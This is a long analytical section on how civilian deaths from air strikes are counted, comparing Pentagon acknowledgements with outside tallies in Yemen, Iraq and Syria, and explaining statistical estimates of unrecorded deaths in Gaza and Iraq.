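An outside count can exceed the Pentagon's because the Pentagon accepted a lower toll for the same strike, has not finished assessing a strike, rejected or never received the report, or counted the dead as fighters. Only the part of the gap that comes from different tolls for the same strike can be estimated from public data with any confidence.

The Yemen Data Project counted 84 dead at Ras Isa port and the Pentagon counted 80, a small difference. For the strike on a detention centre in Saada, which held mostly African migrants, the Pentagon's table, Airwars and Mwatana all list 68 dead. Airwars also lists at least 47 injured. Together, 68 dead and 47 injured make 115, which is probably the number of people held there. The Pentagon's table is therefore almost certainly right, and the conflicting paragraph below it is wrong.

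Mwatana therefore gives the same toll as the Pentagon for the two deadliest strikes, but its total is 55 higher. Unless the outside groups recorded far more than the Pentagon's five deaths in the third strike where it acknowledges civilian casualties, nearly all the extra deaths occurred in strikes where it acknowledges none. The Thaqban strike, which killed at least 11 people, is one of these.

It is much harder to establish whether those strikes are still under review. By February 2026 the Pentagon had accepted three incidents and was assessing 15 more reported by non-governmental organisations, a total of 18. Mwatana documented 39 strikes and Airwars 35 incidents. If all 18 appear on both lists, and all three organisations divide the bombing into incidents in the same way, the Pentagon had rejected or never received reports of 21 of Mwatana's strikes and 17 of Airwars's incidents. The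 Pentagon does not publish the number of reports it has rejected for Yemen, so these figures cannot be checked against its own count.

Readers also can't work out the number of deaths from the number of strikes, because many strikes injured people without killing anyone. Airwars' four latest entries for the campaign, from 29 April to 5 May, record 20 or more injured civilians and none killed. The 15 open cases could account for almost all of the additional deaths or only a few. If the Pentagon published the dates and places of these cases, anyone could quickly look up the tolls in the outside lists and add them up.

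Disputes over who was a civilian could change the counts considerably. By the Pentagon's count, the strikes on Ras Isa and Saada alone killed 148 civilians, more than ACLED's total for the whole campaign, so ACLED must have used lower tolls for those strikes or classed some of the dead as fighters. Airwars' figures put a rough limit on the effect of such disputes. If Airwars applied its Gaza rule in Yemen, it left people whose status the sources disputed out of its minimum of 224 and included them only in its maximum of 270. Disputes over status would then account for part of the gap between the Pentagon's 153 and Airwars' 224 only where the Pentagon called someone a fighter and no public source did. Nobody outside the military can tell how often that happened.

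The gap between official and outside counts is narrower in Yemen than in the war against ISIS. By January 2019 the coalition fighting ISIS had acknowledged at least 1,257 civilian deaths, while outside estimates ran from 7,500 to 12,085, according to The Conversation's *Syria and Iraq RAF killed only one civilian in airstrikes*. The official figure was at most 17 per cent of the outside ones, compared with 68 per cent of Airwars' minimum in Yemen. The Pentagon's total for Yemen comes fairly close to the others largely because it includes two very large strikes. The Pentagon acknowledges harm in only three strikes, against Mwatana's 39. For anyone studying why strikes go wrong, the missing incidents probably matter more than the missing deaths.

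### The military's objections and the counters' replies

The Pentagon's main objection is that outside groups lack its planning data and intelligence, which is a serious problem when the dispute is about who fired. On 5 May 2025 an explosion on a street in Sanaa injured at least 14 people. Most of Airwars' sources blamed the United States, but one blamed a failed Houthi missile aimed at an American drone. The US military also disputed the cause of a blast at a market in Sanaa's Old City. It presented no evidence, according to *Trump's Bombing Campaign in Yemen Killed 95 Civilians in One Week*. The New York Times looked for some and found a video of a missile fragment with Arabic writing that came from a different place. Flight and weapons records could settle such cases quickly.

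However, the Pentagon has made mistakes even about its own strikes. It told Congress that US forces had killed 21 civilians in Iraq and Syria, but Airwars found in 2021 that allied forces had almost certainly killed them. The Pentagon also forgot that it had admitted killing up to 12 civilians in a 2017 raid on a Yemeni village, and blamed the lapse on an "administrative mistake".

Strike video gives the military less of an advantage when the dispute is about how many people died. Karlshoej-Pedersen (2025) points out in *Tracking Civilian Harm from the Use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* that the military usually completes its assessment soon after a strike, while evidence of people under the rubble may take days or weeks to appear. In the war against ISIS, reports from third parties, whose reliability militaries question, led to more than 70 per cent of the coalition's investigations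 into civilian harm.

Militaries also object that the counters rely on hostile media. In Yemen the counters do rely on it, because the Houthis control the places that US forces bombed. The Associated Press (2026), in *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen in 2025, Pentagon finds*, reported that al-Masirah had broadcast the footage of bodies at Ras Isa. For a strike on 2 May 2025, every source that Airwars found quoted the health ministry in Houthi-held Sanaa, so those sources amount to one and do not corroborate each other.

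The Pentagon eventually published the same death tolls as the Houthis for the two largest strikes. The Houthis had claimed 80 killed at Ras Isa, according to the Wikipedia article *March–May 2025 United States attacks in Yemen*, and 68 killed at the detention centre, according to a Guardian headline that the Yemen Data Project (2025) shared that day. The match makes it difficult to dismiss Houthi tolls in general as propaganda. It is not independent confirmation, though, because the Pentagon did no fieldwork and may have adopted the Houthi numbers. Mwatana's interviews and death certificates are better evidence that the numbers are right.

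Pentagon assessors also have to consider whether an adversary has planted a report as disinformation, and British ministers have made a broader version of this argument. Asked why the government had not assessed civilian harm in Gaza itself, the then foreign secretary, David Lammy, blamed an "opaque and contested information environment". Emily Tripp, who directs Airwars, replies in CIPS's *Civilian Harm, Accountability, and the Battle for Truth* that almost every major strike now leaves a digital footprint, and that governments have failed to invest in examining it. Airwars archives each source and shows its grade, so a sceptical official can challenge a particular incident, whereas Lammy's objection applies equally to every incident and gives nobody a way to answer it.

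Militaries have sometimes later accepted outsiders' reports, as Africa Command did over the El Burr strike in Somalia. Mwatana for Human Rights had less success with a dossier on 12 US attacks in Yemen between January 2017 and January 2019, in which it counted at least 38 civilians killed. Central Command replied in April 2021 that it accepted one further death, from a drone strike on 22 January 2019, and repeated an earlier acknowledgement of 12 deaths, according to Mwatana's *Reports of Pentagon Admitting Killing and Injuring Dozens of Civilians in Yemen* (2026). A military's acceptance is fairly good evidence that a report was sound, but rejection is much weaker evidence that it was wrong, since a true report can be rejected for lack of detail.

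### Deaths that public sources miss

An incident count depends on somebody seeing a death and being able to tell others. In ISIS-held parts of Iraq and Syria, most journalists had been killed or had fled, and researchers could rarely visit. Airwars' *Cause For Concern* (2015) describes casualty reports from these areas as fragmentary and difficult to verify. An internet blackout would have a similar effect on a method that starts with social media. Some posts might appear once the connection returned, but by then witnesses may have moved, died or lost their phones. In remote places with few residents, reports are always hard to get.

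A published count can also leave out deaths when there are too many reports to work through. By October 2025, Airwars had identified more than 15,000 incidents of civilian harm in Gaza and had published just over 1,000. Its *Casualty Recording* page now lists 1,294 incidents for Israel and Gaza, less than a tenth of the incidents Airwars had identified. In a very fast air campaign, the size of a published archive may depend more on how many researchers an organisation can pay than on how many people died.

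Covert strikes pose a different problem, because no government acknowledges them. Airwars' *Eroding Transparency* (2020) describes the parallel campaigns that the US military and the CIA have run in Yemen since 2002. According to Airwars, local sources alleged 327 US air strikes and ground actions there during Donald Trump's first term, and the US government declared 181 of them. Another force may have carried out some of the other 146, and some may not have happened. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Escalated Obama's War in Yemen*, Central Command last reported an air strike in mid-2019, but Airwars found 31 later ones. The Pentagon's annual report would not have to include a CIA strike that killed civilians, and if the strike took place far from any town, it might not appear in any count.

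When several air forces bomb the same city, people may know exactly who died but not which air force killed them. On 6 May 2025, the day the US campaign ended, Israeli air strikes on Sanaa's airport and other sites killed three or four civilians and injured up to 35, according to Airwars. Israel declared those strikes. If it had not, residents would have had little reason to blame Israel rather than the United States, which had been bombing the city for weeks. The Royal Air Force had also carried out a strike in Yemen a week earlier. When it is unclear who caused a death, Airwars can grade it as "contested", which keeps it in the archive but excludes it from the main estimate for either country.

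### Why these counts rarely show the use of AI

An Airwars entry may record the date and place, the type of strike, the suspected target, the force responsible, the kind of building hit and the casualties. It has no field for how the military chose the target, and such a field would be hard to fill in. If Maven proposes one house as a target, an analyst proposes the house next door, and the same type of bomb hits both, the craters, fragments and videos will look alike. A fragment may identify the bomb, but not the software that planners used.

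The Saada strike shows how much public evidence can establish. The Intercept reports that an Amnesty International investigation found the strike killed and injured dozens of Ethiopian civilians and no combatants. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Red Cross officials had routinely visited the detention centre and that Central Command should have understood it was off-limits. An outsider can reasonably conclude that the targeting process went badly wrong. But planners might have used an outdated list of protected sites, ignored a warning, or approved a software recommendation without checking it. Each of these errors would have led to the same damage and 68 deaths, so the outcome of the strike can't show which error planners made.

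The public has learned about AI in US and Israeli targeting mainly from a court declaration, a book and press reports. Incident counts can still help an inquiry with access to military records. An exact location and time would let investigators find the strike in the military's files and, if the audit logs survive, check what the software showed the people who approved it.

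## Investigations at strike sites and in released military files

Incident counts seldom show why the military chose to hit a particular place. Four investigations of the air war against ISIS examined this through visits to strike sites, the military's own assessments, or both. Journalists writing for The New York Times carried out two, Amnesty International and Airwars did one jointly, and the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, did one for the Pentagon because Congress had required it. Most of the strikes took place before 2019, when Maven is first known to have been used in targeting, so these investigations mainly show how targeting goes wrong without Maven.

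### Every air strike in three places

For *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) visited nearly 150 air strike sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017, soon after ISIS had lost the area. Their main results come from 103 of these sites. They tried to cover every air strike during ISIS rule in the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara and in Aden, a densely populated district of eastern Mosul. Because the sample includes strikes that killed no civilians, it gives a rate as well as a count.

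In *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an Airwars interview, the two journalists explain that they went from street to street, comparing the destruction with before-and-after satellite images. They left out buildings that ground fighting or demolition had destroyed. At the rest, they interviewed witnesses, dug for bomb fragments and looked for signs of ISIS, such as weapons, literature and the unburied bones of fighters.

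About one in five of the strikes investigated on the ground had killed a civilian. According to the coalition's own data, 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or one in 157. The rate found on the ground was 31 times as high.

The Iraqi air force had dropped some of the bombs. To identify the coalition's strikes, Khan and Gopal gave the coordinates and date ranges of all 103 strikes to US Air Force analysts in Qatar, who compared them with the coalition's strike log. The analysts classified a site as a probable coalition strike if the log recorded a strike within 50 metres of it.

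| Distance from a logged coalition strike | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres | 30 | 6 | at least 21 |
| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 | at least 54 |
| Any distance | 103 | about one in five | 75 |

The rate is similar in each row, but 30 strikes is a small number. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in ten to a little over one in three. Even one in ten would be about 15 times the coalition's rate.

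A bigger weakness of the "31 times" figure is that it compares three built-up places with the whole of Iraq. The 14,000 strikes presumably included many on vehicles and fighting positions in open country, so even a perfect coalition count would probably have given a national rate well below one in five. A comparison within the three places avoids this problem and makes the coalition's record look even worse, because it had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths, including the 21 within 50 metres of strikes in its own log.

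Applying the one-in-five rate to the whole campaign would also be a mistake, and the sample may well understate the danger elsewhere. The sample leaves out western Mosul, where the fighting may have killed more civilians than anywhere else, and all strikes after December 2016, when more ground commanders gained the authority to call them in. Many residents of Shura had fled before the heaviest bombing. Gopal points out that the main local tribe had worked with US forces for years, so the coalition probably had better informants there than in Anbar province.

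All of this depends on whether witnesses can establish that the dead were civilians. Neighbours know who lived in a house, but they may not know that a man secretly worked for ISIS, and his relatives have good reason to deny it. Khan and Gopal therefore mapped the houses where ISIS members had lived, obtained more than 100 sets of coordinates that informants had passed on as suspected ISIS sites, and checked each allegation with local administrators, security forces or health officials. The security forces had little reason to protect the reputation of dead ISIS members, and residents whom the authorities had allowed to return tended to favour the government. Some doubt remains about individual men, but there is much less about the 16 children, aged 14 or under, among the 43 civilians killed in central Qaiyara. The method probably missed other children, because the families of ISIS members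 had fled or were in camps.

Before the article appeared, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, a former commander of the coalition, had argued, as the military usually does, that outsiders cannot match its assessments. But Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded US air forces in the region, told the journalists that finding the truth required "a combination of both" the view from the air and interviews on the ground. More than a month before publication, Khan and Gopal sent the coalition names, photographs and witnesses' contact details for the deaths within 360 metres of a logged strike. Three weeks after publication, the coalition had not commented on any of these deaths.

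### The death toll in Raqqa

Amnesty International and Airwars studied the coalition-backed assault of June to October 2017 on Raqqa, ISIS's Syrian capital. Amnesty's researchers spent almost two months in the city, according to Airwars, which contributed remote analysis. In April 2019 the two organisations published a database of more than 1,600 civilians whom Amnesty International (2019) described as "reportedly killed" in coalition attacks. Amnesty said the coalition had by then admitted about 10 per cent of the deaths.

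The database behind the 1,600 figure draws on public sources as well as site investigations, so not all of those deaths were necessarily confirmed on site. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, a RAND review (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), gives the outside estimate as 774 to 1,600 deaths and the coalition's figure as 178 deaths in 38 incidents. The outside estimate is between four and nine times the official one. Even the low end would mean that the coalition missed or rejected more than three-quarters of the deaths.

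The investigators disagreed more about blame than about causes. Amnesty International argued that the coalition had failed to account for the civilians in every neighbourhood, that adequate surveillance could have saved many of them, and that its conduct broke the laws of war. RAND's study of the battle also found that a lack of good intelligence was a major cause of the deaths, along with conditions on the ground. But RAND wrote that its findings should not be taken as accusing the coalition of violating the law of war, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022).

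The coalition maintained that it had taken all necessary measures to spare civilians. Amnesty International complained that the coalition neither visited strike sites nor interviewed survivors, although its local partners controlled both Raqqa and Mosul and Western politicians had recently travelled there. The military's usual explanation for not visiting, that the territory is hostile, is therefore much weaker after the fighting than during it.

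### How the Pentagon's files came out

In March 2017, Khan also began requesting the military's own assessment of each case under the US Freedom of Information Act, and lawsuits against the Pentagon and Central Command followed. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) analysed the 1,311 assessments The Times had received by then, which ran to more than 5,400 pages. They covered reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had made at least 2,866 such assessments, fewer than 20 of which had previously been public.

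The military had accepted 216 of the 1,311 reports, about one in six, as "more likely than not" true. Its investigators had visited a strike site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. They recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 per cent of the accepted cases. None of the files contained a finding of wrongdoing, and only one recorded a possible breach of the rules of engagement. Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, said that investigators might be unable to reach sites in hostile territory, and that an honest mistake made with the best available information did not in itself justify discipline.

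To test the files, The Times visited the sites of 60 cases the military had accepted and about three dozen it had rejected or not yet assessed. For 35 of the accepted cases, it found both the exact point of impact and people who had been there. It checked the dead against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records.

About 37 per cent of the accepted reports came from journalists or non-governmental organisations that had already investigated on the ground. In those cases the military's toll was close to theirs. In the other cases, The Times found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged, without counting the wives and children of ISIS fighters. This is fairly strong evidence that the military's numbers were more accurate when someone else had done the fieldwork.

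The Times had fewer than half of the assessments, some heavily redacted, and nobody outside the military knows whether the rest are similar. The one-in-six acceptance rate reliably describes the released files but may not hold for the others. Any percentage from the site visits rests on a few dozen places, and reporters could learn most at sites where survivors still lived.

### The errors that recurred

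The files often gave no precise cause, so Khan had to use the accepted cases and the reporting on the ground to work out what had gone wrong. The categories below overlap, and "casualties" includes the injured.

| What went wrong | In the military's files | At the sites The Times visited |
|---|---|---|
| The military took civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of casualties |
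| It did not detect civilians who were present | about a fifth of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| Civilians entered the area after the weapon's release | more than half of accepted cases, 10% of casualties | not given |
| The strike set off other explosives | nearly a third of casualties | half of casualties |

The casualty shares in the right-hand column depend heavily on a few very deadly strikes. In July 2016, for example, US forces bombed what they took for three ISIS staging areas at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. A military investigation later accepted that between seven and 24 civilians might have died. The Times collected names house by house and concluded that the strike had killed more than 120 villagers, who had been sheltering at night in four houses.

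Misidentification was about four times as common at the visited sites as in the files. Assessors who had only the video and intelligence that had misled the original team would tend to draw the same conclusion about who the dead were, which could explain the difference. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, and a colleague made a similar point in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers. They wrote that the military would probably undercount its misidentifications with few troops on the ground.

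The clearest example is the strike that killed four members of the Razzo family in Mosul in September 2015. Khan and Gopal obtained part of the military's investigation through a Freedom of Information request, which shows how the mistake developed. Intelligence reports had identified two neighbouring houses as an ISIS command centre. The source had apparently confused them with a nearby compound that ISIS had briefly occupied and then abandoned. A drone filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days and recorded nothing hostile. Analysts saw no weapons, but noted that ISIS did not carry them openly. They saw men opening a gate to a visitor and judged this consistent with a headquarters. They saw no women or children outdoors, but women in ISIS-held Mosul rarely went out, and the drone had filmed mostly in the afternoon heat.

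An ordinary family home would have looked the same, so the video gave the analysts almost no reason to become more confident. They still treated it as support for what they already believed, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The same thing happened north of Raqqa in November 2016, when a task force took white bags in a walled compound for explosive material and flashes after the first strike for secondary explosions. A later review concluded that the compound was probably a cotton gin and that the flashes were reflections from a nearby building. Urban accepted that confirmation bias was "a real concern".

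Outdated intelligence also caused deaths without any bias by analysts. An informant in Qaiyara told Khan and Gopal that he had reported an ISIS mortar under some trees near the rail yard. ISIS had moved the mortar by the time the coalition bombed the area, and the strike killed five members of a family. Strikes at Tabqa in Syria killed at least ten civilians in March 2017. The intelligence on each of two supposed headquarters there was a single report from months earlier. In about half of the strikes in their sample that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal found no ISIS target nearby. In about a third, civilians had died because they were close to a real target, the explanation coalition officials usually gave.

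When the target was real, the military often failed to see the civilians around it. Before some strikes, analysts scanned for civilians for as little as 11 seconds. Even a long video can miss people under a tree or a market awning. Analysts also misread what they could see. Some assumed that families would run from their homes at the sound of aircraft, but neighbours tended to gather in one house.

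At the sites The Times visited, misidentifications were as common in strikes the military had planned well in advance as in urgent ones, so the speed of combat does not explain them. Urban blamed that speed and the enemy's practice of living among civilians. Both made targeting harder, as did shortages of surveillance drones during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa.

### Why assessors rejected true reports

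More than half of the rejections in the files were made because the military either found no matching strike in the strike log or found several and could not tell which one the report described. About another quarter of the rejected reports lacked basic details, such as a specific location.

Khan and Gopal found evidence that the coalition's strike log was incomplete, although an Air Force captain who assessed allegations told them that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" for where it used its weapons. The analysts called a coalition strike on Qaiyara's water plant unlikely because the nearest entry in the log was 600 metres away, but the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. It had also published a video of a strike on the town's main bridge, and the log did not include that strike. A spokesman explained that the coalition had hit several targets within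 an hour and that the official log included only one of them.

RAND's researchers, who had official access, learned how such gaps arise by interviewing more than 80 officials, officers and NGO staff and analysing a random sample of the more than 3,000 military documents they collected. In some cases staff typed strike records into the log by hand. Some of the team assessing civilian casualties could not access the classified network that held the official damage assessments, and one official had to fly to another country for a copy of an old video database. A staff member at one command knew that data was missing but could not tell RAND how much. In Army Times' *Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess* (2022), RAND's lead author, Michael McNerney, describes spreadsheets scattered across shared drives.

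If the log contained a match, assessors turned to the video. McNerney and colleagues cite an earlier study of Afghanistan in 2010, in which reviews of aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigators later found them. They also report figures from the Joint Chiefs' 2018 study, which suggest that video misses casualties mostly in the deadliest cases. In the war against ISIS, the military's own sources helped to identify 168 of the 191 incidents it accepted, yet outside reports accounted for 58 per cent of the casualties it identified between 2015 and 2017. RAND attributes this to strikes on buildings, where the military most often misses casualties and which tend to kill and injure many more people than strikes in the open.

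RAND concluded that, for strikes on buildings, assessors in effect applied a stricter test than "more likely than not". They tended to reject a report if the video showed no dead civilians, even though the video could not have shown them. In March 2017, US forces hit a school near Raqqa that they believed was full of ISIS fighters, and rejected the first reports of civilian deaths. They reversed this finding after Human Rights Watch sent them information from interviews with local people, including victims' relatives. In January 2017, a strike on three homes in Mosul killed 16 civilians and left ISIS buildings down the street undamaged. The military rejected a report of these deaths after studying 82 seconds of video, and accepted it in September 2020 after years of questions from The Times.

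Assessors sometimes rejected a report because of a detail. After a strike on an electrical substation in the Aden district killed at least 18 civilians, they cited "discrepancies in eyewitness accounts". A witness had correctly said that three bombs hit the substation, but his account of the third did not match the military's records. In another case, an officer looking for a strike on a funeral searched the log for strikes near the closest cemetery and found none. The mourners had been at the dead man's home, where the bomb killed 11 of them.

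RAND's study is particularly credible because the Pentagon sponsored it and reviewed it for security before release, and its researchers had finished in February 2021, ten months before The Times published the files. The study and Khan's article are not fully independent, since Lewis co-authored the study and was a source for the article. But Khan and Gopal had found the errors in the log years earlier, by a different method. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin responded to the criticism by ordering the creation of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

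### Recording the cause as well as the toll

Khan's two investigations describe three strikes in Mosul that each killed four civilians. The strike on the Razzo houses resulted from bad intelligence. In February 2017, the military bombed a hospital after taking it off its list of protected sites in the belief that civilians had left, although analysts had seen images of children there. In April 2016, it targeted an Australian ISIS recruiter and announced his death, but apparently missed him, since he was arrested months later. A casualty report that gives only totals would not show these differences. The military would need to check its sources better to prevent the first kind of error, review its protected list more carefully to prevent the second, and examine its weapons or procedures to prevent the third.

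Counting cases instead of casualties can also make bad luck look like the main problem. More than half of the accepted cases involved someone who walked or drove into the area after the weapon's release, and officials often described these deaths as unavoidable. But these cases made up 10 per cent of the acknowledged casualties. Secondary explosions caused nearly a third, and planners could have foreseen at least half of those at the sites The Times visited, where the targets included bomb factories and a power station. Planners predicted no civilian deaths from the 2015 strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, but as many as 70 people died.

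The military could not easily do this analysis itself, because its forms had no boxes for the factors behind an error. The few spaces for causes and lessons were mostly empty or redacted. Lewis had tried to analyse the files as a group for the 2018 study, but told Khan that almost all of his findings were cut.

RAND proposed a short standard report, preferably within 24 hours of a suspected incident. Besides the toll, the unit would record:

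- how it identified the target as hostile
- whether the harm came from misidentification or from the side effects of hitting the right target
- whether it had expected civilian harm
- whether the site was on or near a protected list
- whether anything obscured the target
- whether the weapon malfunctioned

These entries would distinguish the three Mosul strikes from one another. They would be less useful for detecting outdated intelligence or inadequate surveillance, because RAND's list does not include the age of the intelligence, the number of independent sources or the length of the video. It also does not mention software, although a system's recommendation would fit under how the unit identified the target.

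A cause recorded within a day also reflects only what the unit knows by then. At Tokhar, the unit believed it had killed 85 fighters and no civilians, so it might not have filled in the form. If the military published such codes, readers would need to know whether anyone had since visited the site or spoken to a witness, and whether assessors had changed the code as a result. Without that follow-up, the published causes would probably repeat the pattern in the files, overcounting accidents and undercounting cases of mistaken identity.

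## Statistical estimates of unrecorded deaths

Incident counts, military assessments and site visits start from reported deaths, so researchers use two statistical methods to estimate how many deaths went unreported. In a household survey, interviewers ask a random sample of families who has died and scale up the answers. In capture-recapture, statisticians compare two or more lists of the dead and use the overlap to infer how many people are on none of them. Researchers have used both methods in Gaza since 2023. In Iraq, a leak of US military logs gave them a second list to compare with the press-based count.

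### How two lists give a total

Biologists first used capture-recapture to count fish and birds. Suppose that a hospital list has 60 names, a collection of obituaries has 40, and 20 people are on both. The obituaries then cover a third of the hospital deaths. If they also cover a third of all deaths, their 40 names are a third of the total, so 120 people died. The general formula is:

N = (size of list A × size of list B) / number on both

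Here N = (60 × 40) / 20 = 120. The two lists name 80 different people, which leaves 40 on neither.

The formula works only if nobody enters or leaves the population between the lists, everyone is equally likely to be listed, being on one list does not change the chance of being on the other, and nobody makes mistakes in matching names. In a war, most of these assumptions fail to some degree. Suppose again that 120 people really died and that the lists still have 60 and 40 names:

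| How the lists are related | On both | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Families of hospital patients publish more obituaries than others | 30 | 80 |
| The lists are independent | 20 | 120 |
| Families publish obituaries mainly for people who never reached a hospital | 10 | 240 |

If a clerk misspells a name and researchers fail to link a person's records on two lists, the overlap between the lists shrinks and the estimate rises. A family that died together, with no relative left to report it, may be on neither list, which makes the estimate too low.

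### Three lists of the dead in Gaza

*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, The Lancet, 2025) applied the method to deaths from injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. It used the Palestinian Ministry of Health's hospital list, reports that families submitted to the ministry online, and obituaries on social media. It estimated 64,260 deaths (95 per cent confidence interval 55,298 to 78,525). The ministry had reported 37,877, about 41 per cent fewer than the estimate.

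The three lists name 29,271 different people. (The ministry's count is higher because it includes unidentified bodies.) Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, reanalysed the data and published the overlaps, so anyone can apply the simple formula to each pair:

| Pair of lists | On both | Estimated deaths |
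|---|---|---|
| Hospital (22,347) and online form (7,581) | 2,126 | 79,700 |
| Hospital (22,347) and obituaries (3,190) | 1,370 | 52,000 |
| Online form (7,581) and obituaries (3,190) | 548 | 44,100 |

If the lists were independent, the three results would be about the same. The first is probably too high, because families had less reason to fill in the form if a hospital had already registered the death. The obituaries support this explanation. Among people with an obituary, 14 per cent of those on the hospital list were reported through the form, compared with 19 per cent of those not on it.

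A third list therefore lets statisticians measure some of the dependence and correct for it. They assume that any two lists are related in the same way among people on the third list as among people who are not on it. The number of people on no list is then:

(only on A × only on B × only on C × on all three) / (on just A and B × on just A and C × on just B and C)

For Gaza, this gives (19,048 × 5,104 × 1,469 × 197) / (1,929 × 1,173 × 351), or about 35,400 unlisted deaths and a total of about 64,700. Jamaluddine and colleagues also allowed for age, sex and other factors and averaged several models, and got a very similar result. This agreement does not show that the assumption is right, because the assumption concerns people on no list and nobody can check it from the lists alone.

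Dulce Rubio and colleagues object to averaging the models, because each assumes a different relationship between the lists and at most one can be correct. They also handled incomplete records differently. They estimate 59,441 deaths, with an interval of 50,708 to 68,173. They describe the official undercount as about 26 per cent, but by their own figures 36 per cent of deaths were missing from the official count.

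Two outside experts thought the 2025 study was good but its estimate too precise. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which has made similar estimates for other wars, suggested a range of 47,457 to 88,332 deaths in a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald. That range would mean 20 to 57 per cent of deaths were missing from the official count. Michael Spagat, an economist at Royal Holloway, University of London, agreed that the real number was probably well above the official one but thought it much more uncertain than the paper suggested.

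### The household survey and its critics

Spagat then led a study that did not depend on the ministry's lists, *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026). It reports a survey of 2,000 households that a Palestinian research centre carried out between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Interviewers listed everyone who had lived in the household on 6 October 2023 before asking what had happened to each person. This order makes it harder for respondents to add dead relatives from other households.

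Of the 9,729 people on these lists, 393 had died violently. The researchers weighted the answers to match Gaza's pre-war population by age, sex, home district and household size, so each of these deaths represents about 190 in the population. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure for the same period was 49,090, or 35 per cent lower. The researchers also estimated 8,540 more non-violent deaths than Gaza would have had in peacetime.

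Interviewers could not enter Rafah, Gaza City or the north, so they sampled people who had fled those places. Spagat and colleagues calculate that higher mortality among those who stayed could raise the estimate by 7 to 27 per cent. The survey also missed households with no survivors, and it counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

The main criticism concerns two of the ten interview teams. Mark Zlochin, an independent data analyst, sets it out in The Jewish Chronicle's *Why the Lancet study suggesting a far higher Gaza death toll* (2026). One team did about 8 per cent of the interviews but recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths. Roughly one in six of the people its households listed had died violently, compared with about one in 30 for the other teams. Its households averaged 3.7 people, compared with 5.5 in the general population, and had far fewer children. The second team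 found about twice the mortality of the rest and even smaller households. Location data suggest that interviewers stayed near main roads and that teams sometimes covered the same area. Zlochin concludes that the interviewers chose whoever was easiest to reach.

Zlochin and the demographer Sergio DellaPergola made the criticism in a letter to The Lancet Global Health. They also said some deaths might have been counted twice, according to a Hebrew University press release on AlphaGalileo, *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*. If a household had split between two tents, relatives in either tent could report the same death. Interviewers would rarely have reached both tents, but the household would have had two chances of being selected.

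Spagat and colleagues had tested how the interview team that recorded the most deaths affected the estimate. Without that team's interviews, the estimate falls to 64,100, with an interval of 54,100 to 74,100. They found that three of the team's sampling areas were in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families and five were in heavily attacked places. Interviews with and without a supervisor present showed no discrepancies. In reply to the letter, they said they had noticed and discussed the anomalies early in the survey.

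The shelters are a good reason not to discard all of the team's data. If the researchers selected the shelters at random, the deaths there belong in the sample, and removing them because they are numerous would bias the estimate downwards. But the shelters do not explain all of the team's results. In one area the team recorded deaths in 10 of 20 households, while another team a few buildings away recorded none.

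This matters more for the size of the undercount than for its existence. Without the team that recorded the most deaths, the official count is 23 per cent below the estimate and still outside the margin of error. Zlochin calculates that removing both teams lowers the estimate by more than a fifth, to below about 60,000, which puts the official count within the margin of error. Neither calculation supports the claim that the ministry inflated its total. Daily Sabah's *Study puts Gaza death toll over 75,000, challenges inflation claims* reports that a senior Israeli officer called the ministry's figures broadly accurate in early 2026, but that the army later said this did not reflect official data.

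These percentages are not a reliable guide to later totals. *Fragmented geographies and trauma pathways in the Middle East* puts the official toll at more than 72,200 by 16 March 2026. Some of the increase may be earlier deaths that the ministry recorded after the survey, so the share of deaths missing from the official count could have changed substantially.

The choice of households can matter as much as their number. The medical charity MSF (2025) surveyed 436 households of its Palestinian staff in Gaza and found that just over 2 per cent of household members had died. The share was 4.7 per cent in Spagat's unweighted sample. Aid workers' families may have had better housing, food or medical care than most, so their death rate is weak evidence of the rate in the whole population.

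### Leaked military logs and the press in Iraq

In 2010 WikiLeaks published almost 400,000 secret US military reports from Iraq. The reports recorded about 66,000 civilian deaths, and researchers could compare these records with Iraq Body Count's tally, which came mostly from the press.

Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013), in *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, drew a random sample of 2,500 fatal incidents from the logs and searched for each one in Iraq Body Count. They found likely matches for fewer than a quarter. Nearly all incidents with at least 20 deaths had a match, but fewer than one in five single killings did. Because large incidents account for so many of the victims, the share of logged deaths already in Iraq Body Count was higher, at just under half.

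The press often missed quiet assassinations and skirmishes away from Baghdad, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Iraq Body Count's *Iraq War Logs* (2010) gives a combined total of more than 122,000 civilian deaths, so at least 56,000 were not in the military's logs. Some were missing because the logs began in 2004, after the invasion. From then on, soldiers could record only what they saw or were told.

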